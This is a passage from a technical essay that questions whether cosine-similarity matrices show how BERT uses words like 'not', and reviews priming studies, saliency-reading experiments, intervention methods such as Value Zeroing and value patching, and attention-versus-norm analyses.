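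The 2022 paper's plots of attention weights show *not* and *or* receiving more attention in the middle layers than elsewhere. Kalouli and colleagues associate the middle layers with grammar and the higher layers with meaning, and infer that the model ignores the logical role of these words. But the plots are also compatible with a model that extracts the relevant information from *not* early on and doesn't need to attend to it again.

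The effect of *not* can also pass through other words, as Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma 3. Matrices for all twelve layers would show which vectors are alike at each layer, but not what information moved between the vectors.

### Do related words influence predictions?

These objections show that similarity can mislead, but not how often. The best evidence for the 2022 interpretation comes from experiments on priming. In people, priming means that seeing one word speeds up the response to a related word. For example, readers recognise *pilot* faster after seeing *airplane*.

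Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, looked for a similar effect in BERT. They took 2,112 sets of words from a large collection of human priming experiments, each with a target (*pilot*), a related word (*airplane*) and an unrelated word (*table*). They masked the target in sentences from short stories and put either the related or the unrelated word before each sentence, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a [MASK]."

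They measured the effect using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w)$$

Misra and colleagues subtracted the target's surprisal after the related word from its surprisal after the unrelated word. A positive difference means that the related word made the target more likely than the unrelated word. If *pilot* had a probability of 1/16 after *table* (a surprisal of 4 bits) and 1/4 after *airplane* (2 bits), the difference would be 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

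Both sizes of BERT showed clear priming. The effect was largest in "the last word of this sentence is [MASK]", where almost any word fits, and shrank as the rest of the sentence narrowed down the answer. Synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category had the largest effects in that sentence.

This gives the 2022 interpretation some support. "A mom is not a [MASK]" leaves many answers open, so a related word like *mom* probably has a strong effect on the prediction there. Misra and colleagues changed the input and kept the rest of the sentence fixed, so their result shows the effect of the change on the prediction, whereas a similarity score doesn't show which word influenced the other.

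When the sentence strongly suggested one answer, however, a related word often made that answer less likely. When the unrelated word *meteorite* came before "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast", BERT-large gave *bacon* a probability of 0.78. When *pork* came before it instead, the surprisal of *bacon* rose by more than 4 bits and it dropped out of the top five, while *eggs* came first with 0.20. In another sentence, *painting* fell from 0.79 after *champagne* to 0.10 after *drawing*, because BERT was now more likely to repeat *drawing*.

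Misra and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the related word had to make the target more likely than it was with no added word. In the three most predictable of ten groups of sentences, base-size BERT passed this test in at most 49% of cases when the added word stood alone. A related word can therefore make a prediction either more or less likely. *Pork* and *bacon* would presumably have similar vectors in either case, so the colour of their cell could not show which had happened.

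Kassner and Schütze found that misleading words often change BERT's predictions. They took factual statements that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each. "Birds can [MASK]" gives *fly*, but "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" gives *talk*. In the largest group, with 7,034 facts, BERT got 22% wrong when the added word was random and 60% wrong when it was a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly. With 20 neutral sentences between the highly ranked word and the statement, BERT still got 41% wrong.

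They suggest that BERT mainly matches its current context to similar sentences from its training or from the nearby text. Copying may be part of the reason, since BERT repeats the added word in several of their examples. Still, these results fit Kalouli and colleagues' explanation that BERT neglects function words because a prominent word in the context can distract it.

Models that generate text have a similar weakness. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) tested 13 GPT and Llama models on 109 prompts that contained an irrelevant concept. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with *school bus driver*. The researchers also ran each prompt without the concept and checked which of the two outputs was more similar to the concept. If the concept had no effect, the output of the full prompt should be more similar about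 half the time. It was more similar 61% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

Gonen and colleagues use cosine similarity for two of their three automatic measures, but for a much more limited purpose than in the 2022 study. They use it to detect whether an output has changed. Their evidence that *yellow* caused the change comes from the control prompt, and a similarity matrix has no control of this kind.

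None of the priming experiments compared BERT's cosine similarities with the size of the effects, so they do not show that words with darker cells in the matrix have more influence on a prediction. The experiments also concern words that resemble the target. The 2022 conclusion about function words depends on words with low similarity having little influence, which these experiments do not test for *not*, *or* or *all*.

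### Correlations between similarity and probability

Other studies compare cosine similarity with a model's probabilities. Much of this work concerns the N400, an electrical brain response that is usually stronger when a word is unexpected. In *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) used 1,160 sentences with endings that fit to varying degrees, such as "It's hard to admit when one is" followed by *wrong*, *incorrect*, *lonely* or *screened*. They computed the cosine similarity between the static embedding of the last word and the average of the static embeddings of the words before it.

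The correlation between this similarity and the surprisal of the last word was −0.48 in GPT-2 and −0.20 in an older recurrent network. Surprisal is high when a word is improbable, so the negative correlations mean that words more similar to their context tended to be more probable.

*Language Model Surprisal Explains Multiple N400 Effects* (2024) repeats the comparison for GPT-3 with 500 sentences of the same type. The researchers accessed GPT-3 through an online service, so they took the word vectors from two other systems, GloVe and fastText. Similarity and surprisal had a correlation of −0.46 with the GloVe vectors and −0.61 with the fastText vectors. Similarity therefore accounts for 21% or 37% of the variance in surprisal for GPT-3, compared with 23% for GPT-2.

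These correlations are substantial, but the choice of sentences probably contributes to them. A quarter of the endings were deliberately implausible, like *screened*, and such words are likely to be both improbable and unrelated to the context. People's ratings of how implausible an ending was correlated with GPT-3's surprisal at 0.85, much more strongly than similarity did. Plausibility could therefore be a common cause of a word's probability and its similarity to the context.

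In one comparison from the same study, similarity to the context did not track GPT-3's surprisal. For "On his vacation, he got some much needed", the best ending is *rest*, while *relaxation* is a related ending and *sun* is an unrelated one. People rarely gave either of these words, and they found the two types of ending equally plausible. The two types also had about the same average similarity to the preceding words, but GPT-3's surprisal differed between them. Across all the sentences, surprisal correlated more strongly with an ending's similarity to the best ending (−0.73 and −0.71) than with its similarity to the context, even though the best ending need not appear in the sentence.

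### Why an average is different

Even a perfect correlation of this kind would not justify reading a matrix cell by cell, because it concerns the context as a whole. For a word with vector $p$ and context words with vectors $c_j$, the similarity to the average is

$$\cos(p, \bar{c}) = \frac{\sum_j \lVert c_j \rVert \cos(p, c_j)}{\bigl\lVert \sum_j c_j \bigr\rVert}$$

Comparing a word with the average of the context vectors combines all the cells of a row into one number, in which longer vectors count for more. In the worked example, the average of *mom* and *not* is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Its cosine similarity is higher to *mother* (0.71) than to *father* (0.57), although the model predicts *father*. A word with a similarity of 0 to *mom* and 0.8 to *not* would also get 0.57, so we can't tell from this number which context word is responsible.

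These studies also use static embeddings, while the 2022 matrices use layer-11 vectors for the context words. The models in these studies predict the next word from the words before it, whereas BERT predicts a masked word from the words on both sides of it.

### Similarity after accounting for frequency

Some of the correlation could arise because common words tend to be probable and to have vectors that resemble many others. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using 1,418 versions of language models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three different designs.

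For tens of thousands of words in ordinary web sentences, they predicted the model's log probability from three simple quantities:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w) \approx a + b_1 \log P_1(w) + b_2 \log P_5(w) + b_3 \cos(w, \bar{c})$$

$P_1$ is the word's frequency in a large corpus. $P_5$ estimates how often the word follows the four words before it, based on counts in the same corpus. The last term is the similarity between the word's fastText vector and the average vector of its context. If similarity matters only because it reflects frequency or familiar phrases, $b_3$ should be close to zero.

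The relationship with similarity appeared early in training and lasted until the end in all the models. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations because it comes from ordinary sentences and accounts for two obvious alternative explanations. The precaution was necessary because, with one of the two sets of fastText vectors, similarity to the context had a correlation of almost 0.7 with word frequency.

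The three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variance at their peak, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models depended most on word frequency. The share then fell, but never below half after the first steps of training. Because these percentages combine all three quantities, they do not show that similarity explains most of what a model predicts.

Michaelov and colleagues review the priming study and the earlier correlations in the same paper. They judge the evidence strong that similarity correlates with prediction, but find no direct evidence so far that it plays an explicit causal role. They add that words in a coherent text tend to be close in meaning to what came before, so any model that predicts such text well should predict similar words to some extent, whatever method it uses.

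This judgement is compatible with the priming results. Adding *airplane* makes BERT more likely to predict *pilot*, so the word has a causal effect. But the model may simply have learned that *airplane* and *pilot* often occur together, a possibility Misra and colleagues raise. In that case, the similarity of their vectors would be another result of the same training text, not the cause of the prediction.

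### Why the pictures persuade

A similarity matrix looks much like an explanation, even though this inference is uncertain. Sevastjanova, who shared first authorship of the 2022 matrix study, addressed the general problem that same year in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2022). The paper argues that an explanation of a language model must be faithful (which it calls high fidelity), must be complete, and must either fit the reader's existing ideas about language or help the reader revise them.

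They argue that when an explanation is inadequate, readers tend to fill the gaps with their own reasons, which may have nothing to do with the model. They call this rationalisation. It is especially tempting with language because people understand text without effort and assume they know how it works. A reader who sees *mother* next to a dark cell at *mom* can easily imagine why one word led to the other.

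By these standards, a similarity matrix is a risky explanation. No one has established that it accurately shows how much each context word influenced the prediction. It also leaves out the earlier layers, the effects on competing words and the advantage that common words get in the prediction head. But it fits readers' expectations very well, because *mom* and *mother* obviously belong together and earlier research had already reported that these models neglect *not*.

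Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that an explanation with low fidelity gives a trusting reader a false idea of the model, while a sceptical reader learns nothing from it but comes to no harm. Readers have little reason to be sceptical when an explanation confirms what they already expect. The paper is a thought experiment and does not test readers, but it cites a study by Lai and Tan in which even random heat maps could increase people's trust in a model's predictions.

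*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. The explanations described how much each input had contributed to a forecast, and such texts had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier tests. In five experiments with 2,730 judgements, the explanations did not make the judges more accurate at any task. When the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error, for example, they were right 42% of the time with the figures alone and 39% with an explanation added, a difference small enough to be chance.

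The explanations did raise the judges' stated confidence, but a control experiment showed that this was due to the presence of a text, not its content. The explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at noticing when unusual inputs had made a forecast unreliable. These results fit the concern about false trust, but Lukassen and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people, and human readers might respond differently.

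*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested how people read coloured words. Fifty online workers saw 150 short reviews in which each word's colour supposedly showed its importance to a model, but the colours were random. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each review had been to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings.

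Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words higher, up to a length of about eight letters, and rated words in longer sentences lower. They gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, even when the colour was the same. Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that people were partly rating what they would find important themselves, rather than what was important to the model.

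In a similarity matrix, this would put *not*, *or* and *all*, which are very short, at a further disadvantage. The effect might be weaker if all the cells have the same width, because longer words in this study also had larger coloured areas. A reader who expects *mom* to drive the prediction may still give its dark cell more weight than its colour justifies.

People also seemed to treat a very pale colour as different in kind from a slightly darker one. One worker gave a pale surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", although the colours came from a random number generator. Concluding from a white cell at *all* that the model ignores *all* is a similar inference.

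Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem less important if the two did not form a phrase. If they did, as in *New York*, a strongly coloured first word could make the second seem more important. The pattern changed somewhat when the colours came from a real explanation method. Jacovi and colleagues present their results as proof that such effects exist, but do not claim that they occur in every display.

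The participants in both studies were not specialists, and none saw a similarity matrix. Researchers who know how the colours arise may read them more carefully, though Kalouli and colleagues also relied on visual impressions for their main conclusions. Part of the problem is easy to fix with bar charts, which removed the effect of word length when Schuff and colleagues used them instead of coloured words. The 2022 interface already draws bars for the probabilities of the predicted words and could do the same for the similarities.

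## Measuring a context word's influence by intervention

A context word's influence is a difference between two runs of the model, one on the sentence as it stands and one with that word's contribution removed or altered. Let $\text{logit}(w)$ be the score of a predicted word $w$ in the unaltered run, and $\text{logit}_{-j}(w)$ its score without the contribution of context word $j$. The influence of $j$ on $w$ is then

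$$I_j(w) = \text{logit}(w) - \text{logit}_{-j}(w)$$

Suppose *mother* has a logit of 9 in "A mom is not a [MASK]" and 11 when the contribution of *not* is removed. The influence of *not* on *mother* is −2, so *not* lowers the logit of *mother*, as it should.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines influence in much the same way for models that generate text. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it.

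Deleting a context word such as *not* to measure its influence would shift the position of every later word, which could itself change the prediction. Researchers therefore usually keep the word's place in the sentence and change what is there.

### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, hide the context word as well as the word to be predicted. To measure the effect of *not* in "A mom is not a [MASK]", their method has three steps:

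1. Run BERT on the sentence and save the contextual vector at the gap.
2. Replace *not* with another mask token, run "A mom is [MASK] a [MASK]", and save the vector at the same gap.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. Alternatively, compare the probability that each run gives to a particular word.

Wu and colleagues let every word in a sentence take a turn as the gap, which produces a table they call an impact matrix. If $H_i$ is the vector at gap $i$ and $H_i^{-j}$ is the vector there after masking word $j$ too, each cell is

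$$F_{ij} = \lVert H_i - H_i^{-j} \rVert$$

The table looks like a similarity matrix but need not be symmetric, since the effect of *mom* on the vector at *not* can be larger than the effect of *not* on the vector at *mom*. When BERT splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces together.

One of Wu and colleagues' sentences contains the phrase "social media transitions on Capitol Hill". *Media* and *on* are both next to *transitions*, but the impact between *media* and *transitions* is far greater, which fits the grammar of the phrase. To test this more widely, they used the impact matrices to guess which word each word depends on grammatically. In 1,000 sentences they got 41.7% of these links right, compared with 35.0% for a rule that always picks the next word and 10.2% for a BERT with random weights. When they measured impact with probabilities instead of distances,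 they got 34.1%, slightly worse than the next-word rule. Wu and colleagues point out that the way BERT organises a sentence need not match the way linguists do. A low score therefore doesn't show that the method measures influence badly.

Perturbed masking has two weaknesses as a test of *not*. The distance it measures does not show whether masking *not* made *mother* more or less likely. Masking *not* also differs from removing the negation, because BERT may partly infer the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. If the other words make *not* predictable, masking it will have little effect.

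### Value Zeroing

Masking a word also changes its query and key, and so changes how much attention the other words pay to each other in later layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, by Mohebbi and colleagues, argues that this makes it a poor basis for tracing where information goes. Their alternative, Value Zeroing, leaves the queries and keys alone and removes only the value vector, the part of *not* that attention passes on to other positions. For a single layer, it works as follows:

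1. Run the layer normally and save its output vector at the gap, $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Run the same layer on the same input, but set the value vector of *not* to zero in all twelve heads. Save the new output at the gap, $\tilde{x}_i^{-j}$.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{-j})$$

The other tokens keep their attention weights, which add up to 0.83 if *not* had a weight of 0.17. The altered attention output then goes through the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward step, so the score reflects the whole layer.

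Value Zeroing also uses cosine, but it compares the gap's output vectors from two runs of the layer. The formula includes neither the vector at *not* nor the vector of *mother*. The two runs differ only in the value vectors at one word's position, so any difference between the outputs comes from those vectors. If the gap draws nothing from *not*, the score is exactly zero, however similar *not* is to the predicted word. In the earlier worked example, *not* changed the prediction to *father* although the two words had a cosine similarity of zero. Value Zeroing gives *not* a score of 1.45 and *mom* only 0.05.

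Rogue dimensions are also less of a problem here. A coordinate with the same huge value in both runs makes all the distances at the gap smaller, but it should have little effect on their order. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated their analysis with normalised vectors, Euclidean distance and a rank-based measure, and the pattern stayed the same. They suggest the pattern held because they compare each token with itself.

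However, the method only measures a change in the vector at the gap, which may not affect the prediction head's output. It also covers only one layer at a time. By layer 9, the vector at *not* contains information from other words, so zeroing it removes that information too, but leaves in place what *mom* received from *not* in layer 3. To get a single score for the whole model, Mohebbi and colleagues multiply the score matrices of successive layers, a technique called rollout that only approximates the flow of information.

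### Value patching

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, measure the effect on the prediction itself. They used short biographies from Wikipedia with a hidden pronoun. One text introduces Ron Masak as an actor, continues with *He*, and then hides *his* in "much of [MASK] work is in theater". *Ron*, *Masak*, *actor* and *He* are the cues that could tell the model which pronoun to choose. A contrasting text has *Amy*, *Willinsky*, *actress* and *She* in their places. Value patching then takes these steps:

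1. Run the contrasting text and save the value vectors of all its tokens in every layer.
2. Run the original text and record the probability of *his*, $p$.
3. Run the original text again, but in one layer replace the value vector of one token, such as *He*, with the saved vector from the same position. Record the new probability of *his*, $p^{-j}$.

The score is $p - p^{-j}$, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 gives *He* a score of 0.25 in that layer. The replacement vector comes from a real sentence, so it is less artificial than a vector of zeros. Because the two texts must have the same number of tokens, the researchers chose replacement names that split into as many tokens as the original names.

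Their test set had 1,435 texts with two to six cues each, and they analysed those where the model chose the right pronoun. BERT relied most on the first cue. GPT-2, which reads only the words before the gap, relied most on the last. Value Zeroing showed the same pattern for both models, although BERT without further training also relied heavily on the second cue. The preference for the first cue remained when the researchers removed the surname and replaced the first name with *he* or *she*, so it was not just a preference for names. When a text had only two cues, however, patching the first mattered more for GPT-2. These cues are a first name and a surname, and a surname rarely reveals gender.

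The main patching results come from models fine-tuned to choose pronouns. Each score may also reflect the effect of more than one word, because the contrasting text changes all the cues at once. In the higher layers, the saved vector at *She* may therefore also contain information from *Amy*.

A similarity matrix for *his* would probably be dark at *He*, wherever *He* appeared in the text, because the two words are so similar. The matrix would not show that BERT and GPT-2 rely on cues at opposite ends of the text.

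| Method | What changes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | A mask token replaces the context word | The vector at the gap, or a word's probability, before and after |
| Value Zeroing | The context word's value vectors in one layer become zero | The layer's output at the gap, before and after |
| Value patching | A value vector in one layer comes from a contrasting sentence | The right word's probability, before and after |
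| Similarity matrix | Nothing | The vectors of two different words |

### Tests with a known cue word

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single cue word determines the masked word. In "Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair", for instance, *Kristen* determines that the missing word is *has* rather than *have*. They collected 4,276 such items on grammatical agreement from BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences, and used half to fine-tune the models and the other half for all the tests. BERT chose the right word in 96% of cases without fine-tuning and in 99% with it. Since nothing else in the sentence gives the answer, BERT almost certainly uses the cue word, so a good measure of influence should give that word a high score.

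Two measures can check whether a method gives the cue word a high score. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) illustrates them with the sentence "Karla thinks about it", in which *Karla* is the cue for *thinks*. Suppose a method gives the four words scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first measure is the cue's share of the total score, which is 0.3 here. The second, average precision, depends only on the ranking. *Karla* ranks second, so its average precision is 1/2.

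In the 2023 study, Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other methods did, in BERT and two other models. Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the cue. This matters because Kalouli and colleagues cite attention weights as confirmation of what they saw in their similarity matrices.

The other main test in the 2023 study does not assume that the model uses the cue. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn, replacing it with a token that stands for an unknown word. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, counting only the right and the wrong form of the word. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking out *pictures* lowered the probability of *were* by 0.99. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and each method's scores, combined over all layers:

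| Scores | BERT | BERT with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.26 is modest and means Value Zeroing accounts for only about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variance in how blanking out ranks the words. Value Zeroing did better than the other methods compared, but a word's score does not reliably predict the effect of removing that word.

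The test itself may lower the figure. If one word determines the answer, removing any of the others should have almost no effect, and the ranking of those tiny effects is mostly noise. Rollout could also lower the figure. Abbasi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing with rollout on BERT's judgements of film reviews and concluded that it was not faithful there. They suspect both rollout and the practice of removing one word at a time.

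### Objections to removing words

An intervention can put a model into a state it would never normally reach, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. BERT's training hid about 15% of the tokens in a text, but masking both *not* and the gap in "A mom is not a [MASK]" hides two of the six tokens. Setting a value vector to zeros is even more unusual. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider setting a component to zero a principled choice, unless zero is its normal resting value. One alternative is to use the component's average value.

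Patching in a natural vector does not fully solve this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, an intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the disc, although both of its coordinates occur naturally. They found that several common interventions on real models also produce unusual vectors. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. They call it "pernicious" if the vector activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, because the intervention could then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

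Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. The researchers switched the pathways off to find out which interventions had depended on them. Simple measures of how unusual the altered vector was could not identify those interventions. On sentences with gendered pronouns, two such measures did worse than chance in every model.

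In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units that were active outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement for one type of intervention, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions the model normally uses. Their check can miss cases where each unit stays in its normal range but the combination is unusual. They did not test BERT or the removal of value vectors, so the size of the problem for Value Zeroing is unknown.

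When two words are redundant, so that either is enough for a prediction, removing just one changes almost nothing, and both seem unimportant. Abbasi and colleagues give the example "The movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." Removing only *mediocre* or only *bad* leaves the review negative. As an invented illustration, suppose the probability of a negative verdict is 0.98 for the whole sentence, 0.97 with either word removed, and 0.50 with both removed. Each word then has an influence of 0.01, while the two together have an influence of 0.48.

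Mueller argues that this makes interventions systematically miss certain causes. It also means that the low scores for later gender cues do not show that BERT cannot use them, since the first cue may have made them unnecessary. The texts with several cues were well suited to finding which one the model relies on most, but the scores do not show how well it would perform with the others alone.

One part of a model can hide another's influence in the same way. GPT-2 has attention heads that help it choose the right name to complete a sentence, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) found that the usual method gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When they held other components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the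 backups 0.60. Their method also alters components in sets, because some effects appear only when several change together.

Trying every possible set is very difficult for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a learning procedure instead. It is much easier for the words of a short sentence. "A mom is not a [MASK]" has five context words, so there are only 32 ways to mask some, all or none of them, and a researcher could run every one.

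Blanking out a word and Value Zeroing are both ablations, experiments that remove part of the input or the model. Both remove one word at a time, so both will miss the same redundant words, and some of their agreement may come from this shared weakness. Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model, so they used several kinds of test.

The details of an ablation can also favour one method over another. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares several measures of a token's importance by removing tokens from the input. It excludes "sink" tokens from this comparison because deleting them disproportionately worsens the scores of attention-based measures. Sink tokens carry little meaning, and their vectors point in almost the same direction as the vector at the start of the text.

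This objection is weaker if the question is what the model would have predicted without the word. Blanking out the word answers that question directly, though one must still choose what to put in its place. Value Zeroing is still useful for finding the layers where a word has its effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* seeks a substitute for ablation that takes less computation, because each removal needs another run of the model, but the extra runs hardly matter for a small model and a six-word sentence.

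### Have similarity matrices passed these tests?

No published study seems to have tested word-to-word cosine matrices against known cue words or the effects of blanking words out. The closest is the work of Abbasi and colleagues. Their score, LogAt, applies the model's prediction head to the last-layer vector $c_j$ of each context word and reads off the logit of the predicted word $w$. In the notation for BERT's head, this is

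$$\text{LogAt}_j(w) = e_w \cdot g(c_j) + b_w$$

It uses a dot product rather than a cosine, but it also measures how well a context word's vector matches the predicted word.

In versions of BERT trained to classify text, Abbasi and colleagues masked the words with the highest LogAt scores and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For film reviews, the average drop was 0.364, compared with 0.245 when they masked words in random order and 0.574 when they used a method that traces each word's contribution through BERT's layers. Words that match the prediction therefore tend to have more influence than others, at least in this task, but the tracing method identified influential words much better.

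LogAt's results on the BLiMP sentences show how a similarity score can find the cue word without measuring its influence. Abbasi and colleagues also computed the score for the word *plural*, which was not the word the model had to predict. In RoBERTa, this score found the cue words better than every other method they tried, including Value Zeroing. They attribute this to the fact that the sentences all test agreement in number. The vector of a noun like *museums* probably matches *plural* because it contains information about grammatical number, whether or not the model uses that information to fill the gap. A cosine matrix could do well on the cue-word test for the same reason, so it would need to pass the blank-out test too.

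### How to test the 2022 matrices

The cue-word test would not work on most of the 2022 sentences because it assumes that the model uses the cue. That assumption is reasonable when BERT gets 96% of the answers right. But Kalouli and colleagues chose sentences that the models often get wrong, and whether the models use *not* in them is in dispute, so the effect of each word has to be measured directly.

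For a function word, the best comparison is a sentence with a different word in the same place. The *and*/*or* and *with*/*without* pairs already have this form. In "A mom is not a [MASK]", one could replace *not* with *also*. Pairs such as "All insects have" and "No insect has" are harder to use because the noun and the verb change as well.

The effect of *not* on the choice between a forbidden word $f$ and an allowed word $a$ is then

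$$E = \bigl[\ell(f) - \ell(a)\bigr]_{\text{not}} - \bigl[\ell(f) - \ell(a)\bigr]_{\text{also}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit in each sentence. If the lead of *mother* over *lawyer* shrinks from 5 to 1, as in the earlier example of negation, the effect is −4.

To test the whole matrix, one would mask each context word in turn and record the change in the log probability of each of the ten predicted words. This gives a table of influences with the same rows and columns as the similarity matrix. The rank correlation between the two tables, ignoring the signs of the influences, would show whether darker cells mark more influential words. One should compute this correlation before and after standardising the vectors, and compare it with the result for shuffled cells. Value Zeroing's 0.26 gives a rough idea of what to expect from a method that does measure influence.

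Masking *mom* and *not* together would also reveal their joint effect, which no single cell can show:

$$J(w) = I_{\{\text{mom},\,\text{not}\}}(w) - I_{\text{mom}}(w) - I_{\text{not}}(w)$$

$J(w)$ is zero when the words act independently on the logit of $w$ and nonzero when they interact, for example when *not* lowers the logit of *mother* only if *mom* is present.

If Kalouli and colleagues are right, *not* should have little effect on the predictions where its cell is pale and a larger effect where its cell is dark. If its effect is just as large where the cell is pale, the colours do not show when *not* has little influence. If *not* has little effect whatever the colour of its cell, the models do neglect negation, as the 2022 paper concludes, but the matrices are not evidence for it. BERT may well be such a model, since Kletz and colleagues found that adding a negation changed its top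 prediction less often than adding *very*.

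## Comparison with attention weights

Kalouli and colleagues compared their similarity matrices with attention maps, which colour the same cells by attention weight. They conclude that the attention weights confirm their interpretation of the similarities. The two kinds of picture look much alike, but their cells measure different things, so it isn't obvious what agreement between them would prove.

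### Cell by cell

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but attention weights can differ by direction. For example, a head may give *not* a weight of 0.17 when it updates the vector in the gap, but give the gap a different weight when it updates the vector at *not*.

| | Attention map | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A cell compares | One token's query with another's key | The vectors of two words |
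| Swapping the two words | Usually changes the value | Changes nothing |
| Total of a row | 1, if it includes the start and end markers | Not fixed |
| Tables per sentence in base-size BERT | 144, one per head in each layer | One for the chosen layer |
| Role in the model | The head multiplies value vectors by the weights | None; researchers calculate it afterwards |

The attention weights in a row add up to one, so a cell can turn paler even if the word it stands for does not change. In the invented example near the start, *not* had a weight of 0.17. If the scaled product for *mom* were 4 instead of 2, that weight would drop to 0.04, even though the product for *not* would be the same. In a similarity matrix, changing the vector at *mom* does not affect the cell for *not*.

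The row for the predicted word is a problem in both the similarity matrices and the attention maps. In the run that makes the prediction, each attention head has only one set of weights for the masked position, and all ten predicted words share it. Kalouli and colleagues show attention from each predicted word to the rest of the sentence, so these weights, like the similarities, probably come from a second run with the word already in place.

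### A large weight on a short vector

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Suppose a head updates the gap in "A mom is not a [MASK]" from only three tokens, one of which is the separator, the marker that BERT adds at the end of a text. All the numbers are invented:

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
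| separator | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| mom | 0.20 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |
| not | 0.10 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 |

The head's output is the sum, (0.47, 0.50). Ranking the three tokens by weight alone would reverse their order by contribution. The separator has the largest weight but contributes least, and *not* has the smallest weight but contributes most.

The weight on the separator still has an effect, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. Without the separator, *mom* and *not* would have weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the output would be (1.33, 1.67), about three times as long as it is with the separator. A large weight on a very short vector therefore indicates that the head's output is close to zero, but gives little information about which tokens that output came from.

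### Attention to separator tokens

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran about 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT-base and recorded the attention weights in all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to separator tokens. Each segment had up to 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention.

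More than 90% of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other. If they collected a summary of the text for other tokens to read, we would expect them to attend to the whole segment. Clark and colleagues also measured how much the model's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators had very little effect. They suggest that such attention is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator.

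The weights alone could not show how a head does nothing while giving a token most of its attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the lengths of the vectors. They wrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $f(x)$ is the value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. Their measure of what token $j$ contributes is the length of its term in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, as in the last column of the invented example.

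They applied this to 992 Wikipedia sequences from the 2019 study, using the same version of BERT as the 2022 study of function words. Separators contributed little despite their large weights. For these tokens, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, which offset them. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

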